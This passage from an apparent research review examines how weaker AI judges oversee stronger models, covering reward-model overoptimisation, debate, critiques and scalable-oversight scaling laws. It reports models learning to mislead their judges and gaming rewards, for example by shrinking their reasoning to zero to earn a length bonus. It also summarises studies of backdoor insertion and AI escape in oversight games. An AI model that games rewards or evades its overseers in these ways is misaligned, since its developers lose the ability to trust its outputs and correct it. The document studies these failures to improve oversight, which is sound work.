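Sun and colleagues report that adding the reward models markedly improved results, especially on levels 4 and 5. With 1,024 solutions per problem, a 34-billion-parameter model reached 52.5% on a test set covering all five levels. Models of the same size, also fine-tuned only on the easier problems, reached 43% to 46% with a simple vote over 256 solutions. The larger number of solutions may explain some of the difference.

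This is good evidence that training on easy problems can help with harder ones. But a weighted vote can work even if the reward model misjudges many individual solutions, because it only has to favour right answers slightly. The reward models also came from the same Llemma family as the models whose solutions they scored, and levels 3 and 5 of one competition set are fairly close in difficulty. For the small proof judge, the increase in difficulty was larger, from school competitions to the Putnam, and it kept little of what it had gained from training.

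As models improve, the questions they are given change along with their answers. *Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark designed for this situation. It takes problems from very recent mathematical Olympiads and favors open-ended ones, for which a judge cannot simply match a final answer. The solutions come from the most capable models available, because a judge will have to check such solutions in practice.

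*Hard2Verify* is a much better test than ProcessBench of whether a trained step-checking judge has kept up with newer models. On Hard2Verify, the judge has to assess every step, and any step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong. If step 4 of a twelve-step solution contains an error and five later steps build on it, the judge must reject all six. On ProcessBench, the judge only has to find the first wrong step, and the solutions were written by open models from 2024. Doing well there shows that a judge can check attempts at hard problems, but not that it can check the current best models' attempts.

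### When the judge makes the same mistakes

A judge will probably miss an error that it would have made itself. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) examines this risk, which grows if the mistakes capable models still make become more similar. In its experiments, judges such as Gemma 2 27B evaluate models of up to 72 billion parameters, some of them much larger than the judge.

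Mistakes that a judge shares with the models it grades can distort a comparison between them, even when the judge and the questions stay the same. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of right answers. It rejects 80% of wrong answers when it would not have made the same mistake, but only 20% when it would have. It grades two new models that each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
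|---|---|---|
| True score | 90% | 90% |
| Wrong answers | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong answers the judge would also have given | 30 | 80 |
| Wrong answers the judge catches | 62 | 32 |
| Judge's score | 89.3% | 92.3% |

Model B looks 3 points better only because it is wrong in the same places as the judge.

The misconceptions in *TruthfulQA* suggest how a judge and the model it judges can come to share mistakes. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 gave a true but unhelpful reply about glass reflecting light, while the largest said you would have seven years of bad luck. The superstition is common in human writing, so any model trained on enough of it may repeat the claim, including one that later becomes a judge. GPT-judge could avoid accepting such claims on the benchmark's own questions because its training examples labelled them false. Fine-tuning can therefore remove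 a shared mistake when the labels cover it, but a developer first has to know that the mistake exists.

### How oversight changes as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to put numbers on how a weaker model's chances fall as the capability gap grows. They had models play four games in which one model, the overseer, tries to catch or contain another. They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. Elo ratings come from chess, and the difference between them predicts who will win:

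P(overseer wins) = 1/(1 + 10^((opponent's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

The overseer wins half of its games when the ratings are equal, about 24% when its rating is 200 points lower, and about 9% when it is 400 points lower.

The researchers then compared the models' ratings in each game with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, which the researchers used as a measure of general ability. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. The slope of the line shows how much skill in each role increases with general ability.

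They used these lines to estimate the chance of successful oversight when the opponent's general rating is 400 points above the overseer's. The estimates allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every check must succeed, so two checks that each succeed 70% of the time both succeed only 49% of the time. The estimates use the number of checks that gives the highest overall chance of success.

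| Game | What the overseer has to do | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify the player who is secretly working against the group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden harmful behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

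At this gap, the overseer's estimated accuracy in Debate is barely above the 50% it would get by picking a side at random, even though Debate looks much safer than the other games.

The games differed in who gained more from greater ability. In the main Debate experiment, greater ability helped judges win more often but did not help debaters. In Backdoor Code, the models hiding the harmful behaviour gained more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced backdoors that worked. Working backdoors from stronger models were no more likely to get past the overseer than those from weaker models. This is some evidence that a stronger model's flaws are not always harder to find, though Engels and colleagues note that many of these backdoors would be obvious to a person.

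The overseers were all prompted rather than fine-tuned for the role, so the results don't show what training could add. Fine-tuning might raise an overseer's rating in one game without making it more capable in general. If an overseer were 400 points behind its opponent in that game and training gained it 200, its predicted chance of winning would rise from 9% to 24%. But against a new opponent rated 200 points higher than the first, its chance would fall back to 9%.

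The opponents in these games were also trying to deceive the overseer, unlike a model that just gets a mathematics problem wrong. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a judge would miss ordinary mistakes.

### Retraining the judge

A developer can retrain an outdated judge on the new model's answers, which are easy to collect by running the model. Labeling them may be harder. A program could label every new answer in the DeepScaleR experiment, but essays and medical consultations need experts, and even they may find the new model's mistakes harder to spot.

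Singh and colleagues also tested a shorter update, in which they took judges trained with DPO on older answers and trained them on newer answers for one pass instead of the three used in full training. They recommend this as a balanced way to handle both old and new models, but the judges' accuracies on unfamiliar problems support the recommendation only weakly. The update improved the three judges' accuracy on newer models by 3.3, 0 and 0.7 points, while training from scratch on newer answers improved it by 7.0, 4.3 and 4.4. A longer update might have done better.

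A judge can sometimes help label its own new training data. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes and checks mathematical proofs. Its developers alternated between improving its ability to check proofs and using that ability to improve how it wrote them. As the proofs became harder to check, they spent more computation on checking each one and used the results to train the checker further, without human annotation.

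More computation can help because a judge may occasionally find a flaw it usually misses. If it finds an error in 30% of its attempts, the chance that at least one of eight independent attempts will find it is about 94%. The extra attempts also produce more false alarms, so the developers trained the model to check whether a reported flaw was real. A proof that took eight attempts to assess can then be used to train a judge to assess it correctly in one attempt.

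This method can keep a judge improving, but it can't add labels for errors that the judge never finds. If the judge has no chance of noticing a flaw, eight attempts are no better than one, and the flawed proof goes into the training data labeled correct. *DeepSeekMath-V2* also avoids the problem of a weaker judge, because the same model learns both to write and to check proofs. A small judge would have a harder task keeping up with a separate, much larger model.

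### Arena's judge for new releases

The most direct recent test of a trained judge on new models comes from Arena, which runs the website formerly called Chatbot Arena. Its system, AutoEval, uses a reward model trained on millions of votes from its users to score models on the day they come out, before enough people have voted. AutoEval launched on July 30, 2026, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026).

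To score a new model, AutoEval has it answer prompts that users have sent to the site and that another model has already answered. The reward model scores both answers to each prompt and converts the difference into a probability that users would prefer the new model's answer. Arena then combines these simulated votes with real votes for other models to calculate the new model's rank.

To test AutoEval on newer models, Arena trained a reward model on data up to the end of April 2026 and used it to score all the models released after that. The correlation between AutoEval's ranking and the ranking from people's votes was above 0.98. When two models' true scores differed by more than 10 points, AutoEval ranked the better one higher over 90% of the time, and when they differed by more than 15, it always did. A 10-point lead is small. On the usual Elo scale, it means that people prefer the better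 model about 51.4% of the time.

This is strong evidence that a trained judge can stay useful on models released after its training, at least for a few months and for this purpose. Arena also says its text reward model predicts users' preferences 8% to 10% more accurately than general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. All these figures come from Arena itself, which does not give the reward model's size, so it is unclear how much less capable the judge is than the models it grades.

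Two rankings can have a correlation of 0.98 and still disagree on the order of closely ranked models. For example, reversing the order within each consecutive group of four in a ranking of 40 models puts the best model fourth and the fourth best first. Spearman's rank correlation, the usual measure, is still 0.98 because the strongest models remain near the top and the weakest near the bottom. Someone choosing between two close competitors therefore learns more from the results for pairs of models.

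A good ranking also doesn't mean that the individual verdicts or the scores are accurate. The simulated MMLU judge produced a good ranking but was right only 60% of the time. However, Arena reports that most of AutoEval's scores fell well within the margin of error of the real ones.

Like the votes in the MT-Bench study, Arena's votes record which answer people preferred, not which was correct. If users can't spot a subtle error in a new model's physics answer, they won't penalise it, and neither will a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly. The test also provides little evidence of how accurate the judge would be on models that developers have trained to score well with it.

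Arena says that obvious failures become less common as models improve, differences between good answers become subtler, and users' preferences change. It therefore keeps training its reward model on recent votes as well as old ones, and it updates each AutoEval score once enough people have voted on the new model. Those votes also label answers from the newest models, while most developers of judges would have to pay experts to label them.

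## Training a model against a weaker judge

Arena uses its reward model to score new releases, which do not change in response to the scores. A developer can also use a judge's scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, which changes the model being judged. A judge that scores releases accurately can fail as a training reward, because training makes the answers it overrates more common, including kinds that were too rare to matter in testing.

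Suppose a judge scores answers out of 10. Before training, 60% of a model's answers are right and score 7, 39% are plainly wrong and score 3, and 1% are wrong in a way the judge misses and score 9. Given a right answer and a wrong one from this model, the judge prefers the right one 97.5% of the time. In a simplified version of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its score, then rescales the shares so they add up to 100%.

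| Rounds of training | Right | Plainly wrong | Wrong but overrated | Judge's average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 39% | 1% | 5.5 |
| 5 | 94% | 1% | 5% | 7.1 |
| 10 | 83% | 0% | 17% | 7.3 |
| 20 | 28% | 0% | 72% | 8.4 |

At first, training removes the plainly wrong answers and the model improves. Once those are gone, the judge's average score can only rise if wrong answers that the judge overrates replace right ones. By the tenth round, the judge prefers the wrong answer in more than 99% of pairs, although the way it scores each kind of answer hasn't changed. Its average score rises steadily throughout, so a developer who watched only that average would think the model was still improving.

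### How the true score rises and falls

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave the first quantitative account of this effect, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because tracking it with human labels would have been expensive, they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the ground truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller "proxy" reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 to score well with each proxy, and checked its answers with the gold model during training.

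The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. For reinforcement learning, this formula fitted the gold score well:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gain in the gold score, and d is how far the model's answers have moved from those it gave before training, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). α measures how much quality each unit of distance adds, and β measures how quickly that amount shrinks. Because log d keeps growing, the amount eventually turns negative. The gold score peaks at a distance of e^(α/β − 1), and at about 2.7 times that distance the model is no better than before training.

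The value of α was about the same for every proxy, but β fell smoothly as the proxies got larger. If α is 1, for example, and a larger proxy lowers β from 0.30 to 0.25, the peak moves from a distance of about 10 to about 20, and the best gain in the gold score rises from 3.1 to 5.0. A larger judge therefore allows much more training before the gold score starts to fall, but under the formula it still falls eventually.

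Gao and colleagues think the decline comes mainly from answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy that has learned to reward length keeps rewarding it long after extra length stops helping. Random errors in the judge's scores can't explain the decline. If a score is the true quality plus noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, half of any increase in the score is a real improvement in quality, so training is less efficient but still helps.

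They also tested whether a wider capability gap makes overoptimisation worse, by training models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against a proxy with only 12 million. The larger model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the proxy overrated it by almost the same amount. This result is encouraging for the use of weak judges, but it rests mainly on two model sizes from 2022. The researchers warned that the pattern might not hold once models are capable enough to manipulate the judge.

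A common safeguard is to penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In these experiments, the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. New labels helped more than the penalty did. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while going over the same comparisons four times didn't improve it at all.

Even so, the return on extra labels diminishes quickly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the attainable gain that is roughly proportional to

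√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the judge and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Under this formula, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the limit by only about 40%. Allowing more divergence than the labels can support adds nothing, and may do harm.

They tested the part about labels with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The best gold score rose with the number of comparisons much as predicted, although a plain logarithm fitted almost as well in some tests. They used the proxies to select or reweight answers the model had already written, so they have yet to confirm the result for a model that changes during training.

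### Small judges trained to imitate gpt-oss-120b

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the gold-and-proxy experiment with newer models and asked whether reasoning judges hold up better. Their gold judge, the open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on about 164,000 of these scores.

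Some judges, with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, were trained to give only the score. Others, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning and then trained further with reinforcement learning. On a fixed test, fine-tuning raised the 14-billion-parameter judge's agreement with the gold judge from 41.7 to 87.8, on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

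The researchers then used each judge to train three models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. They trained with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, sampling eight answers to each request. None of these requests were in the judges' training data. At intervals, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the model's answers to another 1,000 requests.

Most models trained against a score-only judge eventually got the maximum score of 9 from it. Their gold scores rose at first and then collapsed, whatever the judge's size. Larger judges generally delayed the collapse and allowed a higher peak, as in the earlier experiments. Penalizing models for moving away from the original model did not prevent the collapse at any of the four strengths tested.

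The 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge did somewhat better than the score-only judge of the same size, with gold scores that peaked higher and then fell less. With the 4- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning judges, the gold scores kept rising, slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then quickly.

When the researchers read the answers, they found that the models had learned to mislead the judges, including the gold judge. The high gold scores looked like a success, but they are not evidence that training with the larger reasoning judges worked as intended. The result also shows that a synthetic experiment like this one stops being informative once the gold judge's own verdicts are wrong.

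Several variations help to explain why the gold scores rose.

| Judge | What it did before scoring | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold scores during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters | Nothing | 87.8 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 14 billion | Read criteria written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8 billion | Reasoned, without having imitated the gold judge | 86.0 | Rose, then collapsed |
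| 8 billion | Reasoned briefly (about 43 tokens) | 79.9 | Declined more than with medium reasoning |
| 8 billion | Reasoned at medium length (about 200 tokens) | 86.0 | Higher than with brief reasoning |
| 8 billion | Reasoned at length (about 980 tokens) | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4 billion | Reasoned at length | 85.9 | Kept rising |

The gold scores kept rising only when the judge had learned to imitate the gold judge's long reasoning. Such a judge may well have learned the gold judge's errors along with its standard. If so, the two would usually overrate the same answers. Using the original Qwen3-4B, without this training, as the reasoning judge produced only small gains in the gold score.

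Among judges that compared two answers, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge chose the gold judge's preferred answer 94.8% of the time, and a score-only one did so 90.0% of the time. Gold ratings again rose in training against the reasoning judge and collapsed in training against the score-only judge. Pairwise judging made training take about six times as long.

### A judge for Indian languages

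Benchmarks with answer keys show more clearly how a judge affects the model it trains. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues, 2026) describes an unreleased experiment at Gnani.AI that used such benchmarks. The researchers fine-tuned a judge with 26 billion parameters (about 4 billion active per token), partly on 98,000 pairs of answers in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. A version of Gemini had labelled the better answer in each pair.

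The judge scored 90.8 on RM-Bench, compared with 87.3 for a specialised judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of its lead came from the hardest pairs, where it scored 86.4 to the larger judge's 77.4. But the comparison relies on labels made by models, and Raj and colleagues have not checked the judge against the preferences of people who speak these languages.

The model trained with this judge had about 32 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, so the judge was not clearly weaker than the model it graded. The model's score rose by 13.2 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and by 8.8 on MMLU-Pro. Because both tests have objective answers, these gains show that the model improved, which a higher score from the judge alone would not.

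The same training damaged skills that the judge's scores did not protect. On tests where the answer is a short phrase from a passage, the model's F1 scores fell by 24 to 38 points, mainly because it now put the phrase in a sentence. When translating into English, it used the right script only 24.5% of the time, down from 98.6%, and often copied the source text instead. Further training to imitate the model from before this stage recovered 81% of the losses across six tests but reversed some of the gains.

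The most extreme failure came from a bonus the developers added alongside the judge's score. The judge compared only final answers, so the length of the model's hidden reasoning drifted. To control it, the developers gave the bonus to whichever attempt had the shortest reasoning. The average length fell from 6,020 characters to zero, while the judge's score improved.

The model could easily earn the bonus by writing less reasoning, and the judge's score did not reveal the problem. The developers next tried a target length, with a penalty for going over or under it. The model's reasoning still shrank by 60%, and its score on AIME, a mathematics competition, fell by more than 25 points. They settled on a penalty that applies only above a generous limit, so the model gains nothing by writing less than that.

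The developers also tried mixing in mathematics and multiple-choice questions that a program could check, intending these to make up 30% of the training. The model got many of them right in all 16 attempts or wrong in all 16, and it can't learn from such questions. Discarding them cut the share to about 20%, and the developers abandoned the run after 30 steps.

### What accuracy on a fixed test predicts

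Accuracy is a reasonable guide to how robust judges will be in training when they are of the same kind and learned from the same source. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxy judges with equal error on held-out comparisons are equally robust when a model is trained against them, even if one is larger and the other had more data. A developer can at least reject a judge that does badly on a fixed test.

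Accuracy is much less useful for comparing judges of different kinds. In the gpt-oss-120b experiments, the 14-billion-parameter score-only judge agreed with the gold judge slightly more often than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did, yet gold scores collapsed in training against the score-only judge and rose in training against the reasoning judge. *R-Align* (2026) reports a similar contrast between two judges with comparable benchmark results, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B. An 8-billion-parameter model kept improving when it trained against Qwen3-14B. When it trained against the larger RRM-32B, its reward rose but its performance collapsed across general knowledge, science, code and instruction following.

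A reasoning judge may not be the better choice for training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) compares reasoning and answer-only judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on creative writing. Reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, but training against answer-only judges often produced better models, according to the gold ratings. Larger answer-only judges also produced better models, even when the judge was bigger than the 4-billion-parameter model being trained.

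A judge that gives every answer to a request the same score teaches the model nothing, and a fixed test can also miss how often this happens. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) measures this separately from the judge's accuracy. Better test questions may help too. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark of individual users' preferences, reports that judges' scores on it match the quality of the answers they help produce much more closely than scores on other benchmarks do, though its developers made this comparison themselves.

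Testing the judge on answers collected before training can't show how it will treat the new kinds of answers the model learns to write. A developer can find that out only by checking new answers during training against something other than the training judge. If experts label 400 answers at each of two checkpoints, they will detect a fall in the true score from 80% to 70% about nine times in ten, even if the judge's score has risen.

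## Help at the time of judging compared with fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a judge before it grades any answers. A developer can instead leave the judge unchanged and help it during grading, by giving it the document an answer draws on or a critique by a stronger model, or by passing the hard cases to a better judge. If this help were enough, developers wouldn't need to pay for fine-tuning.

### Source documents and stated requirements

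In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had the same judges grade the same answers with and without the source material. In one example, someone wanted to know what homeowners pay on average to build an extra storey. The system found three relevant passages but replied that they did not contain enough information to say, although one gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge found nothing wrong in three attempts when it saw only the reply, but caught the mistake when it also saw the passages.

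A more capable judge would probably have missed it as well. The same reply would have been correct if the passages had said nothing about cost. A judge that is given only the reply has to give the same verdict in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. Fine-tuning doesn't solve this either, because practice at grading doesn't give a judge the contents of a document it hasn't read.

The researchers tested three general-purpose judges on 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark on which MiniCheck's small judge matched GPT-4. The judges' balanced accuracy was 56.5% to 58.7% when they saw only the claim and 77.5% to 79.5% when they also saw the document. Seeing the document added about 20 points, while the choice of judge made a difference of only about 2, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash.

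MiniCheck's judge, which has 770 million parameters and always reads the document, scores about 75% on the full benchmark, far better than Opus 4.8 does without the document. Training still matters for a small judge that has the document. Kumar and colleagues also tried a small model trained only to tell whether one statement follows from another, and it scored 62.1%. This comparison is only a rough guide because the two small models differ in more than their training, and the samples differ too.

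The judge may not need the whole document. On 166 answers to questions, a judge that saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source, found 90.8% of the marked errors. A judge that saw the whole source found 92.7% and made slightly fewer false complaints. Giving the judge another item's source raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer, whereas the right source cut them to 7.5.

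A reference answer can also make a judge's verdicts worse. Krumdick and colleagues found that a correct reference answer greatly improved verdicts on questions the judge couldn't answer, but most of their questions had only one right answer. The table gives the balanced accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash on sentences from news summaries and on factual questions.

| What the judge saw besides the answer | News summaries | Factual questions |
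|---|---|---|
| Neither source nor reference | 56.5% | 64.5% |
| Source | 76.9% | 85.2% |
| Reference | 55.2% | 91.9% |
| Both | 61.8% | about 90% |

Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts. When a sentence was true but missing from the reference, the judge tended to mark it as an error, even though it could also check the article. It wrongly flagged 70% of the correct sentences when it had both texts, compared with 31% when it had only the article.

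Kumar and colleagues separately varied whether the judge was given the source and whether it was told what the answer had to do. The source accounted for all of the judge's improvement in finding errors, while the stated requirements did the most to reduce false complaints. This closely fits the distinction between knowledge and a grading standard, but they arrived at this breakdown after the one they had planned failed. Across the study, only 32 of the 81 predictions they tested met the thresholds they had set beforehand.

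Even the right source doesn't always help, because the judge can fail to use it. Having the source improved verdicts on summaries of long documents by only about one point, and it made the judge 7 to 11 points worse at finding errors in translations out of English.

Withholding material from the judge does the most damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues had two small models revise their answers to requests with requirements that a program could check. The answers met 84% of the requirements at first. After one round of advice from a judge that had not seen the request, they met 70%, because the models "corrected" things that were already right. Advice from a judge that had seen the request raised the figure to 88%, but telling the models to revise without advice raised it to 87%. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the request but not its formatting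 and length requirements, as if these were in a separate set of instructions. Its advice still lowered the figure by 8 points.

### A critique from a stronger model

A judge may have all the relevant material and still be unable to find a flaw that a stronger model could point out. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids and applies it to a new one. A program could check every answer.

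In one version of debate, a strong model writes an answer, and a second copy of the model, the critic, writes a response agreeing or disagreeing with it and giving reasons. Both then argue their positions, and a weaker judge rules the answer right or wrong. In the comparison condition, called consultancy, the judge reads the answer and the strong model's defence of it, with no critic.

The table shows the change in macro-F1 when the critic joined. Macro-F1 is the average of the judge's F1 scores on right and wrong answers, so a judge that accepts everything does badly. The last column shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked through the problem itself.

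| Strong model and weaker judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked for itself: no critic / critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points | 99% / 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 | 88% / 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 | 100% / 100% |
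| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 | 82% / 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% / 53% |

Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, mainly by making them accept fewer wrong answers. The gains on ARC-AGI-2 were measured on only 120 puzzles, so they could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 26 points. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt, because that prompt improved the judge's performance without a critic.

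Elasky and colleagues propose that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge working alone. The judges also checked less once they had a critic, and mostly summarised what it had said. The size of the capability gap does not explain the pattern, because the larger Qwen pair and the gpt-oss pair had almost the same difference in problems solved, yet one gained 14 points and the other almost nothing.

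Both conditions held in the three pairs that benefited and failed in the other two, so the study can't show which of them matters more. Five pairs are also too few to rule out some other difference in ability between the models.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Elasky and colleagues repeated the judging for the larger Qwen pair with a judge as large as the model that wrote the answers, which allows a comparison between helping a judge and replacing it with a bigger one. The figures are macro-F1 scores.

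| What the judge read | 35-billion-parameter judge | 122-billion-parameter judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer | 66.1 | 80.1 |
| The answer and its author's defence | 69.2 | 80.5 |
| The answer and one critique | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| The full debate | 83.3 | 83.7 |

Giving the smaller judge one critique helped more than replacing it with a judge three times its size, and the two judges scored the same when both had the critique. This suggests that the judges were mostly adopting the critic's opinion. In all three successful pairs, the judge's score ended up within 3 points of the critic's own. A developer who trusts the critic could use its verdict and skip the judge. The judge is useful when the critic might be wrong or misleading, but the critics in this study had no particular reason to mislead.

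The critic was also a copy of the model that wrote the answer, so it would tend to miss the mistakes that model fails to detect in its own work. The critics did err mostly by endorsing wrong answers.

Earlier results with weaker models were less encouraging. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro debate questions from nine tasks in front of judges of equal or lesser ability. On tasks where the debaters could read an article that the judge couldn't, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, though all of them did better still when they could read it themselves. On text questions where nothing was hidden from the judge, GPT-3.5 did slightly better with a debate than by answering alone, Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear gain, and Gemma 7B did worse.

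One possible reason for the difference is that Kenton and colleagues assigned each debater a side, so one of them always had to defend a wrong answer, while Elasky and colleagues let their critics agree with a right one. The two studies also measured the benefit against different baselines. Both studies found that hearing only one side is risky. When a lone adviser chose which answer to argue for, Kenton and colleagues' judges were about as likely to believe the adviser if the answer was wrong as if it was right.

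Neither Elasky and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues fine-tuned their judges. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on people's verdicts from earlier debates, then used it to judge arguments about short stories that it couldn't read. Before fine-tuning, it sided with a lone adviser 72% of the time, although the adviser was right only half the time. Fine-tuning made it more accurate and better calibrated.

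They also trained the debaters, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, to win. This raised the judge's accuracy by 4 points, even though the debaters weren't rewarded for helping the judge find the truth. The trained debaters quoted about twice as much of the story as they had before training. Training lone advisers to persuade the judge brought no such gain, and these advisers tended to repeat themselves.

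This is fairly good evidence that a judge can benefit from both training and help. However, Arnesen and colleagues' judge was a more capable model than its debaters and lacked only the text of the story, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning would help a judge follow an argument that is too hard for it.

### Passing doubtful answers to a stronger judge

A developer who has a stronger but more expensive judge can save it for the cases where the weaker one is unsure. Huang and colleagues tried this in the 2024 version of their study, under the name CascadedEval. They measured how unsure a fine-tuned judge is by the entropy of its output:

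entropy = −(1/T) Σₜ Σᵥ p log p

T is the number of tokens the judge writes, and p is the probability it gives to each possible token v at position t. If a judge puts 99% of its probability on one verdict and 1% on the other, the entropy is about 0.06. If it is split evenly, the entropy is about 0.69. They then subtract the entropy of the model from before fine-tuning:

adjusted score = entropy of the fine-tuned judge − entropy of the original model

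A low score means fine-tuning has made the judge much surer about an item, which suggests the item resembles the judge's training data. CascadedEval keeps the judge's verdict on the half of the items with the lowest scores and sends the other half to GPT-4.

JudgeLM's average accuracy across four test sets rose from 69.7% to 77.5% when GPT-4 judged half of the items, chosen by a confidence score. GPT-4 alone averaged 78.9%. Choosing the half at random would give an average of about 74.3%, so the confidence score added roughly 3 of the 8 points. Auto-J's results were almost the same. GPT-4 also supplied the labels for one of the four test sets, which inflates the accuracy of any method that uses GPT-4.

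This saves money when a better judge exists, but it doesn't help a developer whose new model is more capable than every available judge. People would then have to judge the doubtful answers, as Huang and colleagues suggest for the least confident cases. Experts would spend their time where it is most useful, and Dorner and colleagues' limit on savings does not rule out large gains from choosing which answers to label. But a judge that has learned to prefer long answers may make mistakes with high confidence. To catch them, the developer would still need experts to label some of the answers the judge is confident about.

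### Combining several weak judges

Several weak judges may be more accurate together than alone if they make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 84% of the time.

In practice their errors are related, because language models learn from much of the same text. Suppose the same five judges are all wrong on one answer in five, because they share a misconception, and make unrelated errors on the rest. Each is still right 70% of the time, but the majority is right only about 79% of the time, and adding more judges like these could not raise that above 80%.

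Repeated readings by a single judge can still remove careless errors. In a three-round version of the revision experiment, Kumar and colleagues found that answers met about 93% of the requirements when the judge read each answer three times and a complaint from any reading counted, compared with 87% when the judge read each answer once. Taking a majority of five verdicts also helped the small proof judge, though less on harder problems.

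A developer can give more weight to the more accurate judges, but first has to identify them. Agreement among the judges doesn't reliably show which are accurate, because judges that share a bias will also agree. Xu, Zeng and colleagues showed that pairwise verdicts alone aren't enough to distinguish a shared bias from real quality, so the developer also needs some trusted labels.

The combined verdicts can also serve as training labels for one small judge, which takes much less compute to run than the whole group. The small judge can learn the group's grading standard, along with any mistakes the group shares. If the group had documents or tools, the small judge will probably need them too.

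### Making the answers easier to check

Fine-tuning the judge and helping it at the time of judging both leave the answers unchanged. A developer who controls the evaluated model can instead train it to write answers that a weak judge can follow. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with prover-verifier games, in which one model learns to write solutions that a small model can evaluate. Elasky and colleagues point out that this training is meant to produce legible reasoning rather than true conclusions.

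Training of this kind could make up for some of a judge's weakness in reasoning, because the judge has fewer steps to fill in, but it doesn't give the judge the knowledge to check a claim about hummingbird anatomy. It also brings back the problem of training against a weaker judge, since the model may learn to write arguments that look easy to follow but contain errors the judge misses. An outside evaluator can't use this training, because they have to grade a model's answers as they are.

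### Matching the help to what the judge lacks

The kinds of help differ in whether they supply subject knowledge, reasoning or a grading standard.

| Help | What it mainly supplies | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Source document | Knowledge | The judge can't find or use the relevant passage |
| Reference answer | Knowledge | Many different answers would be acceptable |
| Stated requirements | Grading standard | Experts can't put the standard fully into words |
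| Running code | Reasoning that a program can do | The question can't be settled by calculation |
| Critique from a stronger model | Reasoning, and sometimes knowledge | The critic is no better than the judge, or the judge doesn't check its claims |
| Stronger judge for doubtful cases | All three | No stronger judge exists, or the weak judge is confidently wrong |
| Several weak judges | Protection against unrelated errors | The judges share a mistake |
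| Answers that are easier to check | Less need for reasoning | The answer is clear, convincing and wrong |

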